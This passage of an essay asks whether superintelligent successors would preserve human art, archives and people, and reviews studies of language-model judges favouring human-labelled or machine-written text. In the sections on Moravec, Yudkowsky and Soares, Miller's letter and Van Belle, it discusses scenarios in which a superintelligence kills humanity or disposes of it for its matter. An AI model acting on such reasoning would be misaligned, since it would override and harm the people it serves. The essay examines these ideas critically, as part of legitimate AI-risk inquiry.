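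This argument is about why art began, but a practice can outlast its origins. People sing long after they have stopped looking for a mate, and hermits paint. In his conclusion, Chakrabarti notes that evolution constantly puts old tools to new uses, and he suspects that our liking for purposeless making "may well transfer" to a superintelligence. But evolution can only reuse what already exists. An eighty-year-old sings because she still has the brain that made singing attractive at twenty. A machine would have nothing similar to reuse unless its makers or its training had put it there.

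Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, raises a similar doubt about music, which he thinks is a "spandrel" of the human brain. Biologists use the word for traits that arise as by-products of others. If music is a side effect of how our brains process sound, a mind with a different design would probably never develop it. But if music evolved because it solved a problem that social creatures face, such as binding a group together, other social minds might arrive at something like it. Researchers still disagree about which explanation is right. Alexander adds that even an AI that started out with art and music might lose them if it were ruthlessly optimised for a specific goal.

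Chakrabarti suggests several motives that could replace the missing ones. Superintelligences might build planetary monuments, or hold galactic versions of the potlatch, a ceremony of the Pacific Northwest at which hosts give away or destroy their wealth. They might expect to meet aliens and make beautiful things to improve their lives. They might have some equivalent of a pleasure drive and create things "just because". Chakrabarti also draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom to suggest that they might simulate the civilisation that made them in order to learn more about it, and likens this to "ancestor worship or museum visits".

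Of these motives, only simulation involves us. The others would give the universe more art, which is what Chakrabarti was asking about, but no reason for the machines to keep ours. A machine that ran simulations to learn about humans would be more like a museum visitor, who may only be curious about the ancestors, than an ancestor worshipper, who reveres them. It might also need the originals less and less as its simulations improved.

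Chakrabarti acknowledges that we are probably doomed to fail when we reason about minds so far beyond ours. That uncertainty applies to his grounds for pessimism as well as to his replacements, so neither establishes whether successors would care for art.

### A machine with a Bach manuscript

Suppose a machine in the museum meets all of Spennemann's conditions. It feels satisfaction when its predictions come true and distress when its power runs low. Older machines taught it their customs, including a ceremony for retiring worn-out processors. It knows its place in a line of machines that began in a human laboratory, it designs admirable bridges, and it understands what people meant when they called things precious. Someone hands it Johann Sebastian Bach's handwritten 1720 copy of his sonatas and partitas for solo violin.

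The machine reads the whole manuscript in a moment. It notices that Bach makes a single violin imply several voices, and that one movement, the Chaconne, builds more than 250 bars on a short repeating pattern. It knows that listeners have wept at this movement, and can predict fairly well in which bars. It also knows that iron in the old ink can slowly eat through the paper, so somebody will have to pay a conservator. Then it plays the Chaconne flawlessly on the museum's violin and hears every note.

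Even if the machine is conscious, it may not like the Chaconne. Consciousness alone doesn't determine what a being's experiences are like or what they make it want. A dog hearing the Chaconne is conscious too, but it probably gets little from it. When a dissonance resolves, a human listener tends to feel tension and then relief. The machine might hear the same two chords as clearly different but equally uninteresting.

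The dog may not understand the music, but even a conscious mind that does understand it may not enjoy it. People with specific musical anhedonia hear normally, can tell a sad tune from a cheerful one, and enjoy food and money as much as anybody, but get no pleasure from music. They grew up among music lovers and have everything on Spennemann's list. If consciousness, understanding and a human upbringing don't guarantee that a person will enjoy Bach, consciousness and understanding can't guarantee it in a machine.

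If beauty is objective, the machine's indifference to it would be a defect, because the machine would be missing something real. But the indifference would be no less likely, since people often miss real things too.

Loving the music wouldn't be enough to make a machine save the manuscript either, since it could memorise the notes and let the ink destroy the paper. A machine that got nothing from music could still treasure the manuscript, just as people who can't read a note queue to see such manuscripts.

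### Learning to care from human records

The machine in this example had no earlier acquaintance with Bach, but real successors might. Children learn to love music like the Chaconne from parents, teachers and friends, and from hearing a great deal of music. A machine trained on human records would have taken in centuries of concert reviews, love letters and arguments about tempo, along with the recordings. Perhaps it would acquire our tastes the way children do. The economist Robin Hanson even counts such learning as a kind of inheritance.

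The main objection is that a machine could learn to describe a feeling without learning to have it. *Ontologies of the Artificial* quotes the argument that training an AI to predict what friendly people say need not make it friendly, just as learning to mimic every drunk in a tavern doesn't make an actor drunk. By the same reasoning, a machine could predict every word a music lover would say about the Chaconne without feeling anything.

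The comparison is good but loaded, because getting drunk takes alcohol, which acting can't supply, whereas people do acquire tastes through practice. An actor who spent years learning the violin for a part might well come to love it. Still, the actor started with a human brain, which was ready to enjoy music before the lessons began. We don't know whether training on human records gives a machine anything equivalent, or only a very good picture of what the enjoyment is like for us. Experiments can test whether current systems act as though they prefer human work, which is some help, but a good mimic would also act that way.

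The records also have gaps. Chakrabarti points out that the AI models of 2023 inherited only the culture that people had written down and put into their training data, and none of what millions of years of evolution give a child. Later systems can learn from far more sound and video, but a recording of a lullaby doesn't convey the experience of being the baby who hears it. And if each generation of machines learned mostly from the one before, the human share of what they learned might shrink until even Bach had only a minor place in it.

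A mind formed on human records would also learn from people who didn't care about their heritage. The records describe curators, but also the lime burners of Rome, who burned ancient marble to make lime, and they include many remarks that Bach is dull. Being formed on these records is therefore a reason to think that successors might come to value human things, and a better reason than their being conscious, but it doesn't settle which humans they would take after.

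Acquiring a taste for music does not guarantee that someone will keep the manuscripts. Bach taught his eldest son, Wilhelm Friedemann, and compiled a book of keyboard pieces for him when he was nine. Wilhelm Friedemann became a celebrated organist and a fine composer, and inherited a large share of his father's manuscripts, but he sold many of them when he was short of money.

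## Whether a superintelligence would keep human history and works

A superintelligence might never be short of money, which was why Wilhelm Friedemann Bach sold manuscripts he had inherited from his father. Several people have predicted that such a machine would remember us, either because remembering would take so few of its resources or because it would be curious. Others have tried to work out whether it would have moral reasons to keep us or our works.

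### Moravec's mind children

The roboticist Hans Moravec, of Carnegie Mellon University, made the most detailed forecasts. He calls intelligent machines our "mind children", and in *Robot* (1999) he predicted that they would "learn our skills, and share our goals and values".

In *After Life*, Moravec (1989) imagines a robot surgeon copying a person's brain into a computer, layer by layer. He would do the same for elephants and whales, whose brains he thinks contain hard-won information, and record at least the DNA of simpler organisms. The resulting civilisation could build on everything life on Earth had learned. Moravec thinks this knowledge might be safer in databanks spread through the universe, because genes and ideas often die out on Earth when conditions change.

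Moravec's civilisation has a motive to keep human history and works because old knowledge is useful. It also includes people who have moved into computers, and they would presumably keep their attachments. A society of machines that had never been human would have only usefulness as a motive.

Moravec also thought that machines could recover what people had failed to keep. The New Atlantis quotes a passage from his book *Mind Children* in which superintelligent archaeologists measure buried objects atom by atom and reconstruct long-dead people in near-perfect detail, an idea the magazine calls preposterous. A collection of old predictions at Elon University includes a bolder version from 1995, in which machines reconstruct the whole of human society by tracing atomic events backward in time. But much of the evidence has left Earth as light, which no machine can catch up with. The light that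 bounced off Bach's desk in 1720 is now about 300 light years away.

If Moravec were right about reconstruction, a machine would have less reason to look after the Chaconne manuscript, since it could make another. He is probably wrong, and that is one reason the manuscript is worth conserving.

In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) expects superminds to remember us only occasionally. He expects their affairs to be as far above human concerns as ours are above those of bacteria, but people do sometimes think about bacteria, even about particular ones under particular microscopes. A supermind might likewise think of some human event, and a powerful one could recall it in such detail that the people in it would be alive again. Moravec concludes that if the superminds spent only an "infinitesimal fraction" of their energy on the human past, they would eventually replay our entire history many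 times.

This argument works only if the supermind spends at least some of its energy on replaying human history. Humanity uses a great deal of energy too, but has spent none on most of the things that would need only a little. The replays might also be unreliable, since Moravec expects some to be accurate and others to be artistically enhanced, depending on what the supermind wants. A supermind that staged a thousand versions of Waterloo, and let Napoleon win half of them, might not care which version had really happened.

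Moravec's best argument, in *The Age of Robots* (1993), is about rules. He describes robot companies and transformed humans that have left Earth and its laws behind. They constantly redesign themselves, but they cannot foresee what would happen if they changed their most basic rules of conduct, so they keep the ones that have long worked. Moravec expects each to have a rarely altered "constitution" at its core, and expects the former companies to retain much of human corporate law.

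That is a good reason for any mind, however clever, to be careful with what it has inherited, because it has to predict the behaviour of a future self that may be cleverer still. But it is only a reason to keep rules that work, and the machines could keep following our corporate law long after destroying all our paintings. Moravec also expects fierce competition, in which entities that fall behind are absorbed by their neighbours. The winners reorganise the losers' materials and useful thoughts to serve other goals, and presumably discard the thoughts they can't use.

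Competition also makes it harder to rely on the machines' upbringing. Moravec told Charles Platt in a 1995 interview for Wired, *Superhumanism*, that robots would learn everything they knew from us and that their goals would imitate ours, but he was talking about robots that still served people. Our question is mostly about the machines he went on to describe, the robot research divisions that bankrupt companies leave unsupervised in space, where they become "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife".

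### Curious machines

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist who has worked on artificial curiosity since about 1990, predicts that AIs will be interested in life and in the civilisation that produced them, at least as long as they don't fully understand it. This condition follows from his theory of curiosity. A machine stores what it has observed in compressed form, and it finds something interesting if learning about it lets the machine compress its records further. The reward is the number of bits saved. For example, if its recordings of Bach take up a million bits, and noticing the repeating pattern in the Chaconne lets it store them in 900,000, its reward is 100,000.

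On this theory, a machine gets no reward from random noise, because it has no pattern to find, or from a nursery rhyme it knows by heart, because there is nothing more to learn. The museum would therefore be fascinating at first and then dull, and a superintelligence might lose interest quickly. Schmidhuber expects most AIs to focus on space, which has far more room and energy than the Earth.

Elon Musk is more optimistic. When he launched his AI company xAI in 2023, he said that a maximally curious AI would be on humanity's side, because humanity makes the universe much more interesting. He has also compared our position with that of chimpanzees, which people could exterminate but are glad to have around.

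Our treatment of chimpanzees gives little reassurance that a curious AI would preserve humanity. People find chimpanzees fascinating, but chimpanzees are endangered anyway because people also want the forests they live in. For decades, people also kept them in laboratories out of curiosity. A curious AI could compare humanity with other uses of the planet, not just with an empty planet, and some of those uses might be more interesting than we are.

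### Yudkowsky and Soares's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, AI researchers who expect that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, answer such forecasts in *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It. They first doubt that a superintelligence would feel curiosity at all. Chess programs win without feeling the dedication and drive to win that human players need. A superintelligence would have to investigate the world and test hypotheses, but it could do so without being fascinated by anything. It might have a messy collection of urges, as we do, but probably very different ones.

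This refutes the idea that curiosity comes automatically with intelligence. It doesn't show that curious machines are impossible, since engineers can reward a machine for learning, as Schmidhuber has done. Even a machine that wasn't fascinated by us would have a practical reason to study us, at least until it had learned what it needed.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a machine that liked interesting things and found humans interesting could find more interesting uses for our matter and energy. It could design new minds to study or talk to, and for almost any set of tastes, the most fascinating possible mind would not be human.

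A superintelligence might happen to find something like humans the most interesting thing possible. Some think the result would probably be horrible. An interesting life need not be a good one, and a machine that enjoyed drama might prefer civil war to peace.

A superintelligence might keep us as part of its own history. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this very unlikely, and add that it wouldn't have to keep us alive to do so. It could preserve our brains in amber, or save a file recording how our atoms were arranged. They can't rule out that it would sometimes run these records as simulated people. The most plausible scenario they know of in which humanity lives on has the machine selling a copy of the record of Earth to distant aliens, who run the people in it for their own purposes.

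All of this is about whether people would survive and have good lives. Yudkowsky and Soares say little about what would happen to the violins. Keeping a violin in a glass case does it little harm, though being kept as a relic would be terrible for a person. In their story about the aliens, nearly everyone would call the outcome a disaster for humanity, yet the archive survives and is even worth money.

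Their argument about better uses for our atoms is also weaker when applied to an archive, which takes up less matter and energy than we do, so the machine gives up less by keeping it. Newly designed minds can replace us only if the machine wants interesting minds. If it wants to know where it came from, it needs records of what actually happened, which an invented civilisation can't provide. But it may not want to know, so their doubts about curiosity still apply.

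A detailed enough archive of human history could itself contain suffering. Moravec thought that a person whom a supermind recalled in full detail would be as alive there as anywhere. If he is right, the victims of every famine would starve again each time machines replayed our history in that detail. Nobody suffers in a scan of a school notebook, so perhaps we should hope for an archive that leaves a good deal out.

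### What keeping us would cost

The machines might one day surround the sun with solar collectors and use nearly all of its light. To spare the Earth, they would have to leave a gap. Seen from the sun, the Earth is a disc with a radius r of about 6,400 kilometres, at a distance d of about 150 million kilometres. Sunlight spreads out over a sphere of radius d, so the Earth's share is the area of the disc divided by the area of the sphere:

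πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output, and that would be enough to sustain the whole living planet. People alone need much less. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies run on about 800 billion watts, although growing their food in fields takes at least a hundred times as much sunlight. People now use about 20 trillion watts for heating, transport, industry and everything else.

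We can estimate the power needed to keep the originals from the world's roughly 100,000 museums. If each drew a million watts, far more than most need, they would use 100 billion watts altogether.

A digital archive is so small that matter is a better measure of it than energy. Moravec supposed that future machines could store one bit in every hundred atoms. A human record of 10²⁵ bits, or more than a trillion terabytes, would be much more than people have stored so far. At Moravec's density, it would need 10²⁷ atoms, which would weigh about 20 kilograms if they were carbon.

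| What the machines keep | What it takes | Share of what they have |
|---|---|---|
| A digital archive | 20 kg of carbon | 1 part in 10²⁹ of the solar system's atoms |
| The originals, in 100,000 museums | 0.1 trillion watts | 3 parts in 10¹⁶ of the sun's output |
| Eight billion people, counting only what their bodies use | 0.8 trillion watts | 2 parts in 10¹⁵ of the sun's output |
| Eight billion people, at today's energy use | 20 trillion watts | 5 parts in 10¹⁴ of the sun's output |
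| The Earth, with its sunlight | 170,000 trillion watts | 4.5 parts in 10¹⁰ of the sun's output |

These figures are rough, but the archive would still be tiny even if machines needed a million times as many atoms for each bit. The differences between the rows matter more than the exact numbers. Leaving the Earth its sunlight would take more than a million times as many resources as running every museum, so machines with a mild interest in us might well keep the archive or the museums but not leave the Earth its sunlight.

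The museums would be harder to keep if the machines wanted the Earth itself for raw material, because they would have to move the originals elsewhere. Even then, the quantities are small. Everything people have built and not yet demolished weighs about a trillion tonnes, or roughly two ten-billionths of the Earth's mass.

However, the figures in the table are for successors that can use the energy of a whole star. Successors that had only just taken over might have no more than the 20 trillion watts that people use now. The museums would then take half a percent of the successors' energy, and governments cut museum budgets to save a much smaller share of their spending. The originals would be in most danger in this early period, and any that were destroyed could not be recovered once energy became plentiful.

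The machines wouldn't have a motive to spare the Earth just because doing so would take a small share of their resources. If someone with 100 billion dollars gave up the same share of her fortune, she would lose 45 dollars. She could spend that on a gift for a stranger, but there are billions of strangers, and none of them would have good reason to expect one from her.

A weak motive can be enough when little is required. She might easily spend 45 dollars on someone she cared about only slightly. Similarly, if the machines had picked up even a faint liking for Bach from human records, it might be enough to save 20 kilograms of carbon, though not a planet. But they would have to like Bach in particular, not just patterned sound, which they could compose for themselves.

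### Letters to future machines

Some people have tried to supply the motive by writing to the machines. The researcher Alexey Turchin wrote one such letter, *Message to Any Future AI* (2017), and hoped that an AI would read it at an early stage. The economist James Miller and three others drew on it for *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (Miller, Häggström and colleagues, 2023), which opens "Dear Computer Superintelligence". They invite people to share copies of their letter so that it may influence the text from which future AIs learn.

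The letter is written for a machine that neither loves nor hates us, so most of its reasons for sparing us appeal to the machine's own interests. The machine will learn much more, and may discover a use for humans. Other powerful AIs may trust it more if it respects our property. Aliens may be watching, and humans could serve as its ambassadors. It may be living in a simulation that tests how it treats people. If it spares us, the agents it creates may follow its example and spare it. The letter also gives a moral reason, which is that science or mathematics might reveal a universal morality that values biological life.

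In *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, Miller (2023) puts humanity's chance of survival at 10 to 40%. He thinks our best hope is that even a machine that doesn't share our values might see a practical benefit in keeping us.

Readers who commented on the letter were often unimpressed. One replied as a machine that wanted only to make squiggles. The machine would keep humans in some form while it was unsure whether they were useful, but it would eventually settle on the best strategy. "Don't expect my current uncertainty to save you for long", it warned. Another reader feared that the letter might save us from extinction but expose us to terrible suffering, because a machine could have a reason to keep people without having a reason to give them lives worth living.

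The squiggle-maker's answer is a serious objection to keeping people. It is a weaker objection to preserving an archive, which would take so few resources that a slight remaining doubt could justify keeping it forever. Miller and colleagues come close to asking for an archive. They beg the machine, if it is determined to kill us, to at least make sure that it could bring us back, which would require extremely good records.

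The appeals to trust are different because they support sparing humans rather than preserving their works. Other AIs, or aliens, might think well of a machine that had let a weaker species live, but they would not trust it more for keeping the works of a species it had killed.

Two years later, Kanad Chakrabarti rewrote the letter, widening its plea to cover the ecosystem and adding a case for human culture (Chakrabarti 2025). People make stories, poems and buildings, sometimes at the expense of their health and comfort. Each generation reinterprets earlier works, and earlier interpretations of them, in light of its own circumstances. Machines have learned from these works, so there may be a good deal of continuity between their minds and ours. Human ways of handling information may also complement the machine's own. A superintelligence that wanted to impress aliens could show them Earth's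 ecosystem as well as its own planet-sized engineering. Chakrabarti asks only for a delay, perhaps of hundreds of years, and for the machine to consult many thoughtful people first.

The best reason in either letter for keeping people and culture together is that works need to be reinterpreted, and keeping a perfect archive of *Hamlet* doesn't produce new performances. But this argument depends on whether only humans can reinterpret them, and Chakrabarti says he doesn't know whether the machine would create meaning or only process information. We have assumed conscious successors that learned from our books, and they might stage *Hamlet* without us. The garden, by contrast, is only an ornament, and the machine could replace it if it found something that impressed aliens more.

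Chakrabarti admits that the exercise is probably quixotic. A superintelligence would already know these arguments and might be able to refute them. One reader of the original letter pointed out that it may be too late to persuade a finished superintelligence, but that a letter in its training data might slightly affect what it became. That seems more promising. Even so, the training data would also contain everything else people have written, including many stories in which machines destroy us.

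### Van Belle's eight principles

Miller and Chakrabarti wrote mostly for machines that might not care about us. In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026), Jean-Paul Van Belle of the University of Cape Town asks instead how a sentient superintelligence with moral beliefs might judge humanity. He proposes eight principles that might guide the superintelligence and says how confident he is in each.

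| Principle | What it predicts | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Recurprocity" | A machine treats us as it hopes its own successor will treat it | High |
| Increasing morality | More sentient beings are more compassionate, fair and grateful | Low |
| Increasing moral acuity | They draw finer distinctions, for instance between good and bad individuals | High |
| Increasing variance | Their moral views differ more than ours, in both directions | High |
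| Insurance | They protect older species, in case something irreplaceable disappears | High |
| Precaution | They protect any being that might be sentient | High |
| Bloodline | They favour their parents and offspring | Low |
| Gradualism | They give less sentient species fewer rights and put their own needs first | High |

Van Belle calls the confidence levels subjective and tentative, and says no empirical evidence supports the principles. The six high ratings also don't make it highly likely that the machines would treat us well. Precaution and insurance favour us, but gradualism works against us. A machine could satisfy all three by keeping a few thousand humans in a comfortable reserve.

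Insurance has the most to do with human culture. Van Belle thinks machines without biological bodies might be unable to reproduce some human experiences, and might then value our capacity to fall in love, laugh or enjoy a meal. He is less hopeful that they would value our art and philosophy, because they may produce far better work themselves. He expects them to value living people more than old paintings, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think machines are more likely to preserve records than to preserve people. Van Belle also advises humility, since people have valued sharks for their fins and rhinoceroses for their horns.

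Recurprocity deserves less confidence than he gives it. The way a machine treats us can affect how its successor treats it only if the successor knows about it and follows the precedent. Miller's point about the agents that a machine creates has the same weakness. Even a machine that trusted in precedent would have to consider how it wanted to be treated, because if it kept only our records, its successor might follow that example and keep only the machine's records.

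Wide variation in superintelligences' moral views would endanger people but help digital archives survive. Among a thousand superintelligences with very different views, one that wanted to kill everybody and had the power to do it would be enough to end humanity, even if the other 999 were kind. But anyone can copy a digital archive, so Bach's music would survive if just one of them cared about it and hid a copy somewhere safe. The original manuscript, like the people, could be lost to a single destructive act, such as a fire.

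Van Belle also has little confidence in the bloodline principle. Caring for one's young is a product of evolution, and he suspects that people began caring for their elderly parents because the old passed on knowledge. He sees no reason to expect either habit in a machine. If he is right, relying on machines to be grateful to us as their makers is risky, whether or not we consider them our descendants.

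### Would greater intelligence bring moral insight?

Van Belle does not assume that intelligence, sentience and morality rise together. Much depends on whether they do, and philosophers have disagreed about the underlying question since the eighteenth century.

In an article for Oxford University Press, the philosopher Tim Mulgan describes two views of what a superintelligent machine would want. Followers of Hume think it could learn everything and still want almost anything, while followers of Kant think that some things are worth wanting and others are not, and that the desires of rational beings will ultimately converge. A reader objected in a comment that Kant's moral principle is purely formal and doesn't direct anyone towards a particular goal. If so, machines could all come to accept it and still disagree about whether to keep human works such as violins.

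Mulgan grants that a superintelligence might be very good at getting what it wants without being rational in Kant's sense. But he thinks a machine could be reliably kind to us only if it understood from the inside what it is like to have goals that can fail and relationships that can go badly. Such a machine would be a rational agent, and if Kant is right, its values would converge with those of other rational agents. In trying to understand the universe, it might discover a God or a cosmic purpose and give up its earlier desires in order to serve that God or purpose.

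Mulgan thinks it would be wishful to expect this to be good news. The God or purpose might have nothing to do with us. Machines that people had designed to be friendly might one day realise that humans don't matter, and reluctantly set us aside. We could end up worse off than if nobody had tried to make them friendly.

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), Leonard Dung rejects two arguments that a superintelligence must be moral. The first is that intelligence and moral reasoning depend on each other, so a superintelligence would have to be good at moral reasoning too. But it could be good at moral reasoning without acting on it, just as a successful swindler can understand very well what honest people consider fair and still cheat them.

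The second argument combines two philosophical views. Moral realists hold that there are moral facts, and a superintelligence would presumably be good at finding facts. Internalists hold that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be wrong without having at least some motivation to avoid it. Together these views seem to imply that the machine would find out what is wrong and be moved to avoid it. But internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. If a machine knew everything else about cruelty and felt no reluctance to be cruel, an internalist could conclude that it had never really judged cruelty to be wrong. Even a machine that did make the judgement might have stronger motives to be cruel.

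We therefore cannot safely assume that a superintelligence would be moral, though it might be. If it were, people would probably benefit more than museums would. Most moral theories condemn killing people for their atoms, but they disagree about whether objects such as violins should be preserved. If G. A. Cohen was right, a moral machine would have some reason to keep a good violin simply because it exists. But if any duty to keep a violin is owed to somebody rather than to the violin itself, a perfectly moral machine that disliked music might do nothing wrong by recycling a violin that nobody else wanted.

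## How today's language models treat human-made work

Researchers cannot yet study how a superintelligence would value human culture. The nearest available substitutes are language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learned from a vast amount of human writing, as the successors in our scenario might, and people already use them to grade essays, screen job applications and recommend products. Researchers can show a model a human work and a machine work and record which it picks. In these experiments, "prefers" means only that the model picks one kind of work more often or gives it a higher score.

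Many models favour text labelled as human-written, but when there are no labels, they often favour machine-written text.

### The halo around human authors

In 1947 the French writer Raymond Queneau published *Exercises in Style*, which tells the same dull story about a bus passenger in 99 styles, including a sonnet, a dream and a telegram. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, took 30 of these versions from Barbara Wright's English translation and had the language model GPT-4 rewrite the story in the same 30 styles. In 2025 they asked 556 people and 13 other models which of the two versions better matched each style.

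Some judges saw no labels, some saw correct ones, and some saw swapped ones, so that GPT-4's version carried Queneau's name.

| Labels | People who chose GPT-4's version | Models that chose GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

The texts were the same in every row, so the labels must account for the differences. When the labels were swapped instead of correct, the share choosing GPT-4's version was 13.7 percentage points higher among people and 34.3 points higher among models.

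Haverals and Martin also give these gaps as Cohen's h, a standard measure of the distance between two proportions. Percentage points can mislead near the ends of the scale, since a rise from 1% to 6% is a much bigger change than a rise from 50% to 55%. Cohen's h corrects for this by turning each proportion into an angle before subtracting. For the models, the calculation is:

h = 2 arcsin √0.641 − 2 arcsin √0.298 ≈ 0.70

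The labels had a fairly small effect on people (effect size h = 0.28) and a fairly large one on models, by the convention that 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Each of the 13 models showed a bigger effect than people did on average, from 0.40 for Llama 4 Maverick to 1.50 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The original labels named Queneau, whose fame might have influenced the models. Haverals and Martin therefore repeated the test on the models with the labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", and again with a label crediting an award-winning AI. The models favoured the human label about as strongly each time.

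The models also had to explain their choices, and the standards they cited changed with the labels. Wright's Cockney version spells out the accent so heavily that a reader almost has to say it aloud, while GPT-4's relies on words such as "geezer". The models chose GPT-4's version 23% of the time with correct labels and 90% with swapped labels. One model praised the "extensive phonetic representation" in Wright's version when it was labelled as human-written, while another called the same text "nearly incomprehensible" when it was labelled as AI-written. Haverals and Martin warn that these explanations may not reveal how the models decided, because the models wrote them after choosing.

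A lipogram is a text that avoids a particular letter, in this case *e*. GPT-4's attempt contained nine *e*s. Even so, the models' preference for it rose from 29% when it was labelled correctly to 64% when it was labelled as human-written. People's preference for it fell from 39% to 18% with the same change. Each figure is based on only 30 to 40 judgments, but the results suggest that labelling a text as human-written can make a model overlook a mistake that anyone could find by counting.

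A second experiment tested whether the effect was specific to GPT-4's writing. Fourteen models each wrote a version in each of the 30 styles and judged every model's versions against Queneau's, making 17,596 judgments. They chose the machine-written version 39.9% of the time with correct labels and 65.7% of the time with swapped ones. Swapping the labels on the same two texts reversed a model's choice about a third of the time.

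Haverals and Martin suspect that the models learned from people to favour human-made work. Human writing about machine-made art is often scornful, and developers train models further by rewarding answers that people rate highly, which may teach the models to defer to people. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments measure the preference and don't test its cause.

### Smaller effects in newer models

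In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) tested three models much newer than those that judged Queneau. He used four texts he wrote himself, including an account of junior chess in Wales. He asked each model to score the writing from 0 to 10 and changed only the filename, for example from "Document_from_Sergey" to "Document_from_ChatGPT". He collected 10,944 scores.

GPT-6.1 Sol scored files with an AI's name an average of 0.09 points lower than files with Popov's first name or no name. Gemini 4 Argon scored them 0.20 points lower, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored them 0.12 points higher. The effect also varied by text: Sonnet took off 0.15 points for an AI's name on a teaching assignment and added 0.23 on a chapter of a popular book. Four texts are too few to show what is typical, so Popov ran a second study with 90 texts written by models. He found the same average biases, and much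 of the effect again depended on the text.

These effects are much smaller than the ones in the Queneau experiment, but the halo effect has not necessarily weakened. Haverals and Martin made their judges choose between two texts, where a slight leaning can decide a close choice, while Popov's models scored one text at a time. "From ChatGPT" in a filename is also ambiguous, since it could mean that ChatGPT only passed the document on.

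Other experiments suggest that models respond to an author's reputation as well as to whether the author is human. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude's name raised scores and Gemini's lowered them. In another experiment, models favoured experts over unspecified humans, humans over language models, and language models over unknown authors. If that ranking holds generally, models might rate an anonymous human diary below one attributed to a language model.

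Even people don't always favour work labelled as human. In *Know Your Author* (2026), 254 people read a very short story that was labelled as human, labelled as AI, or left unlabelled. The labels made no reliable difference to how creative or enjoyable people found the story, although they thought it had taken far longer to write when it was labelled as human.

### Machines that choose machine prose

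To test the influence of the writing itself, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, asked five models to recommend products, scientific papers and films without labels showing who had written the descriptions. Each of the 109 products, 100 papers and 250 films had two descriptions: a human-written one, such as an online advertisement, a paper's abstract or a plot summary from Wikipedia, and one written by a language model. Thirteen research assistants made similar choices, also without knowing who had written what. The table shows how often each group chose the description by GPT-4.

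| What the judges were choosing | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

Both descriptions were of the same product, paper or film, so the item itself could not justify choosing one over the other. When the weaker GPT-3.5 wrote the machine descriptions, the models chose them less often, and for films no more often than people did.

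Yu (2025) raised three doubts in a published comment, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*. Nobody had told the models who wrote the descriptions, so they might have liked a style without favouring machines as a group. The machine-written descriptions might also have been better, especially if amateurs had written the human ones. And if developers had trained the models to recognise effective writing, their choices might reflect efficiency rather than prejudice.

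Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, answered that sellers often hire professionals to write product descriptions and that scientists take great care over abstracts. They had counted as bias only how much more models favoured machine prose than people did, since a real difference in quality would also affect people's choices. They accepted that the models might simply be reacting to a style.

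Comparing the models with people is the right idea, but only about six people judged each kind of item. It seems safest to conclude that the models favoured machine prose considerably more than these people did, and to leave open whether either group had good taste.

The models' preference for model-written text does not seem to be mainly a preference for their own writing. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) tested this by reanalysing 21,828 choices made by the five models, which had also written the model-written descriptions. On products, models chose their own descriptions over human ones 78.8% of the time, and other models' descriptions over human ones 77.5% of the time. Across all three kinds of item, the advantage for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.14). The analysis would almost certainly have detected an advantage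 of five points, but could easily have missed one of two or three.

All five models preferred GPT-4's product descriptions, each choosing them at least 77% of the time. Żatuchin discloses that he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, which would benefit from a finding that models share preferences, but anyone can check his figures against the public data. His result covers only these five models, none newer than 2024.

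*Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) found a similar shared preference when models compared summaries. They preferred the machine-written ones, including those by smaller models, and did so more strongly the less the machine's summary resembled the human one. The paper suggests that machine prose may have a recognisable style that persists across differences in training. Żatuchin mentions another possible explanation, that models give higher scores to text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. Human writing can be predictable too, so on this explanation models would not score text lower simply because a human wrote it.

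Models' preference for machine prose may also depend on its purpose, so a model that prefers machine-written advertisements may not prefer machine-written literature. When Haverals and Martin removed the authorship labels, their 13 models chose GPT-4's writing over Queneau's almost exactly half the time.

### Models that recommend AI

Models also seem biased towards AI as a field. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for five recommendations on what to study, which career to choose, where to invest or what company to start. None of the 100 questions mentioned AI, but it appeared in 75% of the lists and usually came first.

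Recommending AI might have been good advice, so the researchers also tested the models on questions with known answers. The models estimated the pay for 2,004 American jobs, half of them in AI and half closely matched jobs outside it. They overestimated the AI salaries by 11.0% on average and the others by 3.5%. Changing only the job title to one that mentioned AI raised a model's estimate by about 10%, although the real AI jobs paid only 2.7% more than their matches. The models also overestimated how many degrees AI courses award, by a wider margin than for similar computing courses.

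Trabelsi and colleagues' results are weak evidence about how models treat human work, because people hold the AI jobs and degrees that the models rated. A model could overstate what AI engineers earn and still favour Queneau's name over GPT-4's.

### Why both preferences can be real

The experiments are consistent if a model doesn't have one overall attitude to human work. When a text is labelled with its supposed author, the model's response draws on what it has learned about such authors. The model may like the text's vocabulary, rhythm and structure without connecting them with any author, much as people may enjoy a wine's taste but change their opinion when they see the price.

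Both preferences could have come from people. People have written at length about how soulless machine-made art is, and a model that learned from that writing could pick up the prejudice. People have also rewarded models for clear, polished answers, and a model that learned to write that way might look for the same qualities in other texts. Even the high salary estimates may reflect years of excited news about AI. But the models reacted to the labels more strongly than people did, and they liked machine prose more than the research assistants did. A society of machines that inherited our attitudes might likewise exaggerate them.

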